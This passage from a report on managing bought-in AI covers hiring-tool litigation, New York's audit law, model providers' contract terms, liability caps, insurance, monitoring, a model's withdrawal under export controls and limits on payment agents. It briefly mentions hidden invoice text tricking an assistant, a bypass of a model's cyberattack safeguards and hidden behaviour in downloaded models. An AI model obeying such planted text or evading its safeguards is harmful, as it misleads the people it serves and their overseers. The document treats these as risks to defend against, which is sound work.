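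*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, concerns the supplier's liability. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He and other applicants claim that its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the ruling depended heavily on how much of the hiring decision employers had handed to the software. The applicants alleged that it did the employers' traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

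The case has since grown:

- In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action on age discrimination, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* reports.
- In 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over practices that look neutral but put older people at a disadvantage. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive, but the judge let the claims continue.
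- On 22 June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California's employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the applicants had linked the case to the state by alleging that Workday designs and runs the tools there.
- In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

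No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. At this stage the judge asks only whether the applicants would have a case if what they say is true. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the March 2026 order as "not much, carry on", though some headlines suggested more.

If the agent theory succeeds, vendors whose software rejects people could be liable, but the employers that use it would not be released from liability. The case may even encourage vendors to insist that employers make every decision, which would leave an employer worse off if its staff accept whatever the software suggests.

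### What happened when New York City required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. These duties fall on the employer even if a vendor built the tool.

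In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so they found reports for fewer than 5% of the employers.

The 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. The researchers call this null compliance and blame the law's design.

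The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and had found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

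New York's law is narrow, and employers may behave differently under a law with larger fines. But other laws share the feature that caused the most trouble, which is that companies decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it is on the high-risk list. The provider has to document its reasons and register the system, so authorities can at least find out about the decision. New York's employers did not have to record anything when they decided that the law didn't apply to them.

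### Whoever controls the model or whoever controls the use

Lawmakers disagree about which company should have most of the duties. Some would assign them to the company that controls the model, because it can fix a fault once for everybody. Otherwise, each of a vendor's clients has to test separately whether hidden text in an invoice can trick the same assistant. Small deployers may also lack the skill to find the fault, and none of them can retrain the model. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models follows this approach for catastrophic risks.

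The other side points out that a model's risk depends on how it is used. A deployer can use the same model to draft a marketing email or to tell a customer that her flooded kitchen isn't covered, and the provider may not know about either use. A provider that was liable for every use might forbid the risky ones or charge everybody more, including customers who only want help with emails. The deployer chooses the use, profits from it, knows its own customers and can add a human check. On this view, it should also pay when the choice turns out badly, as Air Canada did.

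Each argument is right about some faults. The model provider can best deal with a weakness that appears in every product built on its model. The vendor can best fix a filter that blocks the wrong replies, and only the insurer can reliably tell whether an answer misreads its policy. A law that gave one of them the whole duty would make it responsible for faults it can't find or repair. It makes more sense to make each company responsible for the faults it can prevent most cheaply, and to require the others to share the information it needs.

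For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider and most of its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. For an insurer's ordinary claims assistant, the Act does not require the vendor to tell the insurer how often the assistant is wrong, or to give notice before the model changes.

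## How contracts divide the losses

The insurer can ask its vendor to promise a maximum error rate and notice of model changes. Their contract also sets how much the vendor pays if the claims assistant gives a wrong answer, but it can't remove the insurer's legal duties to its own customers. A second contract, between the vendor and the model provider, matters almost as much because it limits how much of a loss the vendor can pass on to the provider. The insurer doesn't sign that contract and may never see it.

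### What the model providers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS) decline to promise that a model's answers will be correct. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to decide whether an answer suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging accuracy. AWS (2026) provides its services "as is".

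| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it pays for ordinary losses | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months | Fees from the past 12 months for the service at fault |
| Promise about quality | None | The service will broadly match its documentation | None |
| Use of customers' data | No training | No training unless the customer agrees | Only to run the service or obey the law |
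| Notice of changes | 30 days for most new contract terms | An email if an update materially reduces what the service can do | 12 months before it drops an important function, with exceptions |

AWS last updated its agreement on 1 June 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, dates Anthropic's terms to 17 June 2025 (*Anthropic Commercial Terms*). It reports that OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 (ConductAtlas, 2026), with the same exceptions to the liability cap as before (*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026). The OpenAI entries on quality and data come from the May 2025 version, so a vendor should check them against the current one.

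Providers also restrict how customers use their models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating patients, and make customers responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026) reports that Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk activities to AI agents in October 2026.

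Anthropic's customers must tell their own users not to rely on the model's factual statements without checking them. If the vendor builds on an Anthropic model, a policyholder with a burst pipe may see a warning to check what the assistant says about her policy. The warning might not protect the insurer, since the tribunal in the Air Canada case didn't expect customers to double-check the chatbot. A clear warning might have helped the airline, but an assistant is much less useful if customers can't rely on it.

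Customers sometimes have to indemnify the provider too, which means promising to cover its losses from a lawsuit. If the assistant runs on AWS and a policyholder sues AWS over a wrong answer, the vendor would have to cover AWS's losses, because the indemnity extends to any outsider's claim about a customer's use of the services. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar clause for claims about customers' applications. Neither agreement caps these payments, so the vendor could owe AWS an unlimited amount over a wrong answer for which AWS would owe the vendor at most a year's fees. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who cover claims about the data they supply and about uses that break its rules.

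### Copyright cover and its conditions

Copyright claims are one large risk that providers do accept. If a publisher claims that an answer copies its book, Anthropic and OpenAI will defend the customer and pay the damages, and the cap on liability doesn't apply. Microsoft made a similar promise in 2023. These promises are valuable to an advertising agency, but they don't protect the insurer from its main risk, which is wrong advice about flood cover.

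OpenAI also withholds cover in six situations, including when the customer turned off OpenAI's filters, and when the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, the condition on combinations could exclude almost anything a vendor builds. The claims assistant, for example, combines a model with a document search and a filter. Anthropic's version excludes a claim only to the extent that the combination caused it. If the model reproduced a page from its training data, the vendor's document search wouldn't be the cause, so Anthropic's cover should still apply.

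Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what customers must do. A customer that can configure the safety settings must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test whether the product reproduces other people's content, deal with any significant problem, and keep the report. For open-ended writing, two filters must also be on. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove it did all this. A vendor that never ran the test could discover after it is sued that it has no cover, so the insurer should ask for the report before signing.

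Cover also varies between one company's products. Google Cloud publishes a list of covered services, and a Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* limits cover to paid use. AWS added three products to its list in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI excludes beta services, so a vendor that turns on a preview feature would have no cover for it.

The provider makes these promises to its customer, which here is the vendor. The insurer needs a separate indemnity from the vendor, and it may not get one. Under terms dated December 2024, the indemnity from IPsoft, a software company that sells AI features to businesses, does not cover copyright claims about output. IPsoft also asks its customers to follow its suppliers' terms.

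### Clauses the insurer has to ask for

The vendor's standard contract may leave out several promises that the insurer needs:

- Data. Anthropic's promise not to train on customers' messages binds only Anthropic. The vendor should make the same promise for itself and its subcontractors.
- Model changes. A new model can do everything the old one did and still misread more policies, in which case OpenAI's duty to report reduced functionality might not apply. The insurer should ask for notice of any change to the model or the vendor's instructions, with enough time to repeat its tests.
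- Audits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement offers customers a copy of an independent security audit once a year. That won't show how often the assistant is wrong, so the insurer needs the right to test it and see its logs.
- Incidents. The main text of Anthropic's terms contains no duty to report incidents, and handles data privacy in a separate addendum. The insurer could require the vendor to report within two days if another client finds a serious fault.
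- Subcontractors. The vendor should answer for the model provider and the logging company as if their mistakes were its own.

A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) gives customers five business days to decide whether to leave after OpenAI announces reduced functionality. A vendor would struggle to test a replacement in that time, let alone give its clients time to test it.

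The insurer should also attach the vendor's questionnaire answers to the contract and state that they are binding. AWS's agreement expressly excludes extra terms that come from a customer's questionnaire or request for proposals. If the vendor uses a similar clause, the insurer may not be able to enforce the answers it collected before buying.

### A loss of $3 million

Suppose the insurer pays the vendor $240,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. After a model update, the assistant tells 1,500 customers that their policies cover flood damage when they don't. The customers pay for repairs because of this advice, and the insurer has to reimburse them $2,000 each, or $3 million in total.

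With the cap, the vendor pays at most $240,000 and the insurer bears the other $2.76 million, or 92% of the loss. The insurer may not recover even the $240,000, because it has to show that the vendor broke a promise, which is difficult if the contract provides the assistant "as is". Contracts like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS also exclude indirect losses, and the vendor could argue that payments to the insurer's customers are indirect.

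The result would be different if the assistant had wrongly refused valid claims. The insurer owed that money all along, so paying it late isn't a loss the vendor caused. The insurer could try to recover only its extra costs, such as legal fees and staff time. Customers would suffer most of the harm in the meantime, and the contract gives them nothing.

The vendor may in turn claim against its supplier. Suppose it spent $1 million on AWS over the year, but only $60,000 of this on Bedrock, the service that supplies the model. AWS's cap counts only fees for the service at fault, so the vendor could recover at most $60,000. The table shows the best result that the insurer could expect under four versions of its contract:

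| Insurer's contract with the vendor | Insurer bears | Vendor bears | AWS bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $2,760,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor pays only what it recovers from AWS | $2,940,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Cap of three times the yearly fee | $2,280,000 | $660,000 | $60,000 |
| No promise that the vendor broke | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A lower cap on the vendor's own claim against AWS doesn't change the insurer's share unless the contract links the two, as in the second row, but it makes the vendor more likely to run out of money. If ten similar clients had the same problem, the vendor would owe them $2.4 million. Even if it spent ten times as much on Bedrock, it could recover at most $600,000 and would have to pay the other $1.8 million itself. The $60,000 is an optimistic estimate, because AWS promises nothing about accuracy.

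The wording of a liability cap can also matter. If the insurer pays $20,000 a month and the loss happens after three months, a cap based on fees "paid" in the past year is only $60,000. National Law Review suggests basing caps on amounts "paid or payable" and multiplying them in some cases. The insurer could avoid the problem by setting the cap as a dollar amount in the contract.

### What companies sign in practice

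Advice on what buyers should demand is easier to find than evidence of what they get. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack published by Stanford University, provides the best-known figures. It uses data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts as fair, to compare AI vendors' contracts with online software contracts in general.

| Clause | AI vendors | Online software in general |
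|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to follow all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Lets the vendor use data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors covered copyright and similar claims by third parties. On these figures, liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts, and AI vendors differ more in how little they promise about the product.

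Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, but it may have been very small. All the percentages for AI vendors fit a sample of 24, though they also fit some larger samples. If there were 24, 17% would be four contracts, and even with a random sample the true share could be from about 5% to 37%. Xira describes Mack as the chief executive of TermScout, which benefits if buyers worry about unfair terms.

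The 92% figure seems surprising, given that Anthropic and OpenAI promise not to train on business customers' data. One explanation is that many AI vendors build on these companies' models but write their own, looser terms. Another is the scoring method, as TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* acknowledges that contracts that don't mention training data are hard to score because the omission could favour either side.

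Large buyers probably get better terms, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that acts for both buyers and sellers, reports that more deals now include accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results. Vendors resist some of these terms, and the change is clearest where AI does critical work. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* says customers can sometimes get a higher liability cap by paying for a more expensive plan. A retailer that clicks "I agree" on a $30 subscription will almost certainly get the standard terms.

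An insurer that does get an accuracy threshold into its contract has to define it carefully. Suppose the vendor promises no more than one serious error per 1,000 answers, and the insurer checks 3,000 random answers each quarter. An assistant exactly at the limit would average three serious errors per check, but by chance it would fairly often make five or six. It would make seven or more only about 3% of the time. The contract could therefore require a refund or a fix at seven errors, and specify who decides what counts as a serious error. Without such a rule, the two companies would probably disagree about whether a fourth error breached the contract.

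### The case for caps and the case against them

Providers have a good argument for capping their liability. A provider sees the requests a vendor's software sends but doesn't know how much money depends on each answer. Suppose a vendor pays a provider $60,000 a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $3 million loss. The expected loss is $30,000 a year, so a provider that accepted the whole risk would need to raise its price by half to cover it. Another customer may pay the same $60,000 to draft marketing emails, with almost no risk. If the provider can't tell the two apart, it has to charge both more or turn both away.

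Buyers reply that they can't price the risk either, since they can't inspect the model and may not be told when it changes. The cap also gives the provider less reason to prevent expensive faults, because the provider pays $60,000 whether the loss is $100,000 or $3 million. Losing customers after a scandal would be a stronger incentive, but wrong answers about home insurance rarely cause one.

The providers' argument is much weaker when a vendor makes it. The insurer's vendor sells a claims assistant, so it knows that wrong answers can cost its clients money, and it can learn from all its clients how often this happens. With the same 1% chance of a $3 million loss, raising the vendor's cap from $240,000 to $720,000 would add an expected cost of $4,800 a year, or 2% of the fee. Covering the whole loss would add $27,600, or 11.5%. In practice, the vendor would need to charge more than these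 amounts, because one faulty update could affect all its clients at once. Still, the insurer could reasonably offer a slightly higher fee for a higher cap.

Vendors also argue that they can't guarantee the output of a probabilistic system. This is a fair objection to promising that every answer will be right, but not to promising a maximum error rate. National Law Review suggests that if the vendor refuses to cover losses from inaccurate answers, the buyer can use the refusal to negotiate for error detection or human review. For the insurer, these safeguards may be worth more than a higher cap. An employee who catches four errors in five would reduce the $3 million loss to $600,000, as long as the vendor's software lets someone check answers before they go out.

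### Insurance for the rest

The insurer can try to insure the remaining $2.76 million. A professional liability policy often covers claims over wrong advice, but some companies that sell these policies now exclude AI. *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide on the State of AI website, describes an exclusion from one such company, Hamilton, for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" generative AI. Wording this broad might exclude a claim even if an employee approved the assistant's answer. The guide reports that another company, W. R. Berkley, has an exclusion that removes AI claims from professional liability cover and from the policies that protect directors and fiduciaries.

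The site isn't wholly reliable, since it wrongly states that Anthropic publishes no standing indemnity. Also, two examples don't show how common such exclusions are. The insurer should read its own policy and ask in writing whether it covers the claims assistant. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover the loss, but the insurer won't know until somebody disputes a claim.

Dedicated AI policies also exist. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold cover for AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London for claims caused by AI errors. If the insurer bought $2 million of cover and agreed to bear the first $250,000 of any loss, the policy would pay $2 million after the vendor paid its $240,000, and the insurer would bear the remaining $760,000. The insurer should also ask the vendor for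 proof of insurance, because a vendor with only $50,000 in the bank could not pay anything close to a $720,000 cap on its own.

According to the State of AI guide, by January 2026 several underwriters required companies renewing their policies to give warranties about their AI governance and evidence that their contracts with clients deal with AI. In insurance, a warranty is a statement that the policyholder guarantees to be true, and the underwriter may be able to refuse a claim if it is false. The people who sign these warranties therefore need to know whether anyone in their company bypasses the governance process. A company that guarantees a full review of every high-tier system could lose its cover if one department skipped a review.

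## Monitoring, model updates and loss of access after launch

The insurer's approval applies to the version of the claims assistant that it tested. If the assistant launches in April, by October the vendor may have moved it to another model and rewritten its instructions, and claims handlers may have started using it to draft letters to builders. The test results, the vendor file and any warranty the insurer gave its own underwriter would then no longer describe the system in use.

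### Why an approval goes stale

| What changes | Example | How the insurer could find out | What it should repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor replaces a model that the provider is retiring | Notice from the vendor | The launch tests |
| The vendor's instructions | Shorter answers, which leave out exceptions | Notice, or different answers to a fixed set of questions | The tests on past cases |
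| The terms | The provider starts storing messages for 30 days | Reading the new terms | The privacy review |
| The use | Handlers draft letters to builders | Logs, or asking the system's owner | The risk tier |
| The questions | A stormy winter, or a new kind of policy | Counting the subjects of messages | Tests on the new subjects |

GitHub often changes the models available in Copilot, its coding assistant. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models on 1 September. It suggested three replacements for Opus 4.6, including Claude Opus 4.7. On 3 September, it announced that it would remove Opus 4.7 as well, on 2 October. A company that had picked Opus 4.7 as its replacement would have had to switch models twice in about two months.

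Individual subscribers with annual plans could keep using another of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, after business customers lost access to it. A vendor can therefore sometimes supply an old model for longer, and the insurer could ask for longer access in its contract.

New models can also appear without anyone requesting them. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) describes a policy that took effect on 26 August. Any model that a company's administrator has never switched on or off becomes available to staff automatically, unless the company changes the default. The policy excludes downloadable models and those that GitHub's data retention agreement doesn't cover.

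That second exception matters because a newer model can come with different data terms. When Copilot added Claude Fable 5.1 in September, GitHub warned that the model, unlike other Claude models there, required data retention by default. If the insurer's privacy staff had approved Copilot on the understanding that nobody keeps the data, they would need to review that approval before allowing the new model.

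### Fixed versions and repeated tests

If the model provider offers fixed versions, the vendor can choose one and keep using it until the provider retires it. This prevents surprise model updates and gives the insurer time to test the successor. But the vendor's instructions, the document search and any filter that the provider runs in front of the model can still change, so the vendor should record the version of each.

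Before a change, the insurer can run the 300 cases from its launch test on both the old and new versions. Staff have already marked the old answers, so they can concentrate on cases where the outcome differs. These are easy to find if the assistant labels each answer "covered", "not covered" or "ask a colleague". If the labels differ in 30 cases, marking those takes two and a half hours, compared with 25 hours for all 300.

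Suppose 20 of the 30 are improvements and 10 are new mistakes. The new version is better on average, but all 10 mistakes might concern flood damage, so the insurer should read them before it agrees to the change. Staff should also read some of the answers with matching labels, because an answer can have the right label and still tell the customer to send the wrong documents. Adding new cases each time also helps, because the vendor may have seen the old ones.

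### What to watch in a live system

The insurer can monitor the model with little extra work by counting the wrong refusals that its employee already catches, about 20 a month. It can investigate if there are 30 or more in a month, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If an update doubled the number of wrong refusals, the employee would catch about 40 a month, and the count would reach 30 about 95% of the time.

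A falling count is harder to interpret, because the assistant may have improved or the employee may have started approving refusals without reading them. To find out which, the insurer could add ten made-up refusals that are clearly wrong to the queue each month, make sure they never reach a customer, and count how many the employee catches.

The employee doesn't see answers that wrongly promise cover, so the insurer also needs to check a random sample. Suppose staff spend about 42 hours a month checking 500 answers, normally find about five errors and investigate if they find ten. If the error rate doubled, they would have only a little more than a 50% chance of noticing in any given month. It makes sense to check more answers in the weeks after a known change and fewer when nothing has changed.

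Complaints arrive late, and customers who believe a wrong answer don't complain, but staff should still match each complaint to the answer that caused it. An insurer may learn more by counting the customers whose claims were paid after the assistant had told them they had no cover.

All of this depends on logs. For each answer, the insurer needs to record the customer's message, the documents the assistant found, the versions of the model and instructions, the reply, and any correction by staff. The logs will contain medical details, so the insurer should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

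### Incidents and re-approval

Suppose an update in November makes the assistant misread flood exclusions, and the insurer notices nine days later. After someone has taken the chat window off the website, an incident plan might continue like this:

1. Save the logs before the vendor deletes or overwrites them.
2. Search for every answer about flood damage since the update.
3. Write to those customers with the correct answer, and pay anyone who lost money by relying on the wrong one.
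4. Tell the vendor, and any authority that the law requires the insurer to inform.
5. Add the failed questions to the test cases, and relaunch only when the assistant passes.

Without usable logs, the insurer would have to contact everyone who had used the assistant in those nine days. At 50,000 messages a month, that means following up about 15,000 messages.

A company should also review its systems at regular intervals, because some changes are too gradual to trigger a review. The insurer might review high-tier uses every year and medium-tier ones every two years. If each review of a high-tier use takes ten hours, the insurer's 30 high-tier uses need 300 hours a year. An approval that expires unless the owner renews it is safer than a reminder, because the insurer will then switch off a forgotten system.

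### How many UK financial firms monitor their systems

In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, monitoring was much less common than having a policy. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms that completed the full survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Similar shares reported testing for data leaks and reviewing systems periodically.

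These may not be the same firms each time, so the share that does all three could be anywhere from almost none to about half. The published figures also don't show how many of its systems each firm monitors, so a bank that monitors its fraud detector but not its chatbot might still have answered yes.

Companies seem to have particular trouble with AI systems they buy. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk management principles to vendors' models, and 49% named overseeing systems that third parties provide or heavily influence as a problem. While 77% reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed themselves, far fewer said the same of AI they had bought.

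Most of these firms have little reason to blame gaps in monitoring on the number of systems they use. Only about 7% of reported systems were highly material, and almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems of any kind. A small firm may have only one or two systems that need close monitoring and could check the others much less often.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's newest models

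On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export control rules. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

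Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the US used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the weakness grave, while Anthropic said that other public models could find the same software flaws. Customers lost access regardless of how serious the weakness was.

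The effects reached them through their vendors. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day but left the other Claude models available. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a trade website article, reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. AWS removed both models for all Bedrock users. The article notes that no contract could exempt a customer from the order.

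An automatic switch to another model keeps a service running, but an untested model may then be answering customers without anyone noticing. This is probably fine for a meeting-notes tool. With the claims assistant, the insurer might prefer to show an error message and queue requests for staff, unless it has already tested the substitute.

The British MP Alistair Carns said that hospitals in Britain had been piloting Fable 5, the withdrawn model, according to the customer service publication CXM (2026). It is hard to know how much the hospitals lost, because the model had been available for only three days.

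Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, with the cloud platforms to follow. Its new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Users are notified when a request is blocked, and the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. A company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would therefore have had to test it again in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

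There is little evidence of how companies responded. Digital Today, relaying a CNBC report, describes renewed interest in models that companies can run themselves. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, told executives to build systems that can work with different models.

*This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of respondents said cost and performance outweighed concerns about depending on foreign technology. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that there was no ready alternative to the American models.

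Some large companies use several suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses American, European and Chinese models, while Renault has worked with Google, Microsoft, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek. Having several models makes these companies less vulnerable if one is withdrawn, though they may have chosen them for price or performance.

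The June case was a fairly mild test of how well companies cope with losing access to models. The models were new, older ones stayed available, and access returned within three weeks. An order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would do much more damage.

Companies still can't tell which models they might lose access to. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. The insurer could reasonably ask its vendor to keep the claims assistant on an established model until there is a tested substitute for the newer one.

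### A few suppliers behind many products

In the UK survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. In 2024, the Bank of England put the share of the top three cloud providers at 73% and that of the top three model providers at only 44%. The rise from 73% to 79% is uncertain, like the survey's other changes over time. The figures also count relationships rather than spending, so a small storage contract could count as much as the system that runs a bank's payments.

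The pattern extends beyond Britain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80% of the firms.

Buying from two vendors gives less protection when both depend on the same model. Suppose the insurer keeps a second claims assistant as a backup, and each assistant is unavailable 1% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each assistant's downtime comes from a model they share, both will be down at once for at least 44 hours a year.

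British regulators now oversee some of the largest suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, meaning their failure could threaten the financial system. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, warned that because so many firms use the same providers, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

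The list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, although both supply models to many financial firms. Among survey respondents, 40% rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

In an exit plan, a company sets out what would replace a supplier, who decides to switch and how long the switch would take. For the claims assistant, the insurer could choose a backup model from another provider, test it on the insurer's 300 cases, and keep its own copy of the policy documents and test cases. Then, on a quiet day, the vendor could move 5% of messages to the backup while staff time the switch and check the answers. This trial is likely to reveal problems that people would miss when writing the plan, such as an archive that only works with the original model.

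The contract should also cover withdrawal of the model. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, recommends terms that set out what happens when a model becomes unavailable. The insurer might ask for a refund, help with moving its data, and the right to end the contract if the replacement fails its tests.

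### Models that a company can download

A company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers keeps its copy even if the provider goes bankrupt. But it then has to do work that a provider or vendor would otherwise do:

| | Closed model, through a vendor | Downloadable model, through a vendor | Downloadable model, run by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take it away | Provider, vendor or government | Vendor or government | A government could still ban its use |
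| Who decides when it changes | Provider and vendor | Vendor | Insurer |
| Who supplies the filters | Provider and vendor | Vendor | Insurer |
| Who installs a fix for a new weakness | Provider or vendor | Vendor | Insurer |

The models that GitHub removed from Copilot on 2 October included Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone with suitable computers could keep running the downloaded model, but Copilot customers had 29 days to move to its successor or another model.

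In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They can't withdraw the insurer's copy, but they also can't repair it. If someone discovers that hidden text in an invoice can trick the model, the insurer has to find out, install a new version or build a filter, then repeat its tests.

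Many of the downloadable models that Western companies use are Chinese. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and GitHub offers both DeepSeek and Kimi to its customers, although an administrator has to switch them on. In the Cambridge survey, 15% of financial firms used DeepSeek. A firm that uses DeepSeek's online service sends DeepSeek every message, but one that runs the weights on its own computers doesn't need to send it any data.

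Even when a company runs a Chinese model privately, the model may have biases or deliberately hidden behaviour from its training that nobody can reliably find by examining the weights. Tests on the insurer's own cases would reveal only some of these problems, which can occur in a model from any country. A government could also restrict the use of Chinese models, and a company that had built several products on one would then have to replace it in all of them.

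Running its own model for a single chatbot would probably cost the insurer more than the added security is worth. A large bank with hundreds of AI uses and its own specialists has more reason to run its own. Other companies could keep a tested downloadable model as a backup, which would protect them if their usual model were suddenly withdrawn, without making them responsible for updates every day.

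### Agents need permissions, limits and a way to stop them

Of the UK firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents. Most used them to support people's decisions, but 46% had agents that could act within set rules. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement, and 16% used agents for automated messages to customers.

An agent that takes actions can do harm faster than staff can review its work. Suppose the insurer lets the claims assistant pay claims of up to $500, and a fault makes it approve 40 invalid ones an hour. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday, it could pay out $1.2 million. A limit of $10,000 per calendar day would cap the loss over those four days at $40,000.

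Permissions should be as narrow as the task allows. The agent needs its own login so that its actions are logged separately from those of staff. It may need to read one customer's policy and claim, but it doesn't need access to the whole archive or permission to change a customer's bank details. The payment and claims software should enforce these restrictions, because a hidden instruction in an invoice might cause the model to ignore a rule in its prompt.

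Human approval works for some actions, but at 40 payments an hour, checking each one for a minute would take 16 hours of staff time a day. People who approve hundreds of similar payments also tend to stop reading them. The insurer could require approval only for payments above $200 or to a new bank account, and check a sample of the rest. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, also doubted that firms could rely on a person to approve every action.

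The limits one company sets on its agents won't prevent problems that arise when many companies' agents react in the same way. According to the FCA's *Mills Review*, risks shift from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system as firms and consumers delegate more to AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. An insurer can do little about this alone, but it can avoid giving its agent powers the agent doesn't need.

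The insurer should be able to stop an agent by revoking its login and blocking its payments, without the agent's cooperation or the vendor's help. Closing the chat window isn't enough if the agent is still working through a queue of claims. An abrupt stop can also leave a payment sent but not recorded, and an employee may then pay the customer again. Before launch, the insurer should therefore use test data to practise revoking the login halfway through a claim, and check whether staff can tell what the agent has already done.

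## Which gaps recur across industries, and why

Most evidence on how companies assess the AI they buy comes from surveys in which they describe their own practice. Financial supervisors can check such accounts, and supervisors in Britain, Australia and Singapore have all examined how financial firms manage AI. In all three countries, AI from suppliers caused particular difficulties.

### Britain: examples of good and poor practice

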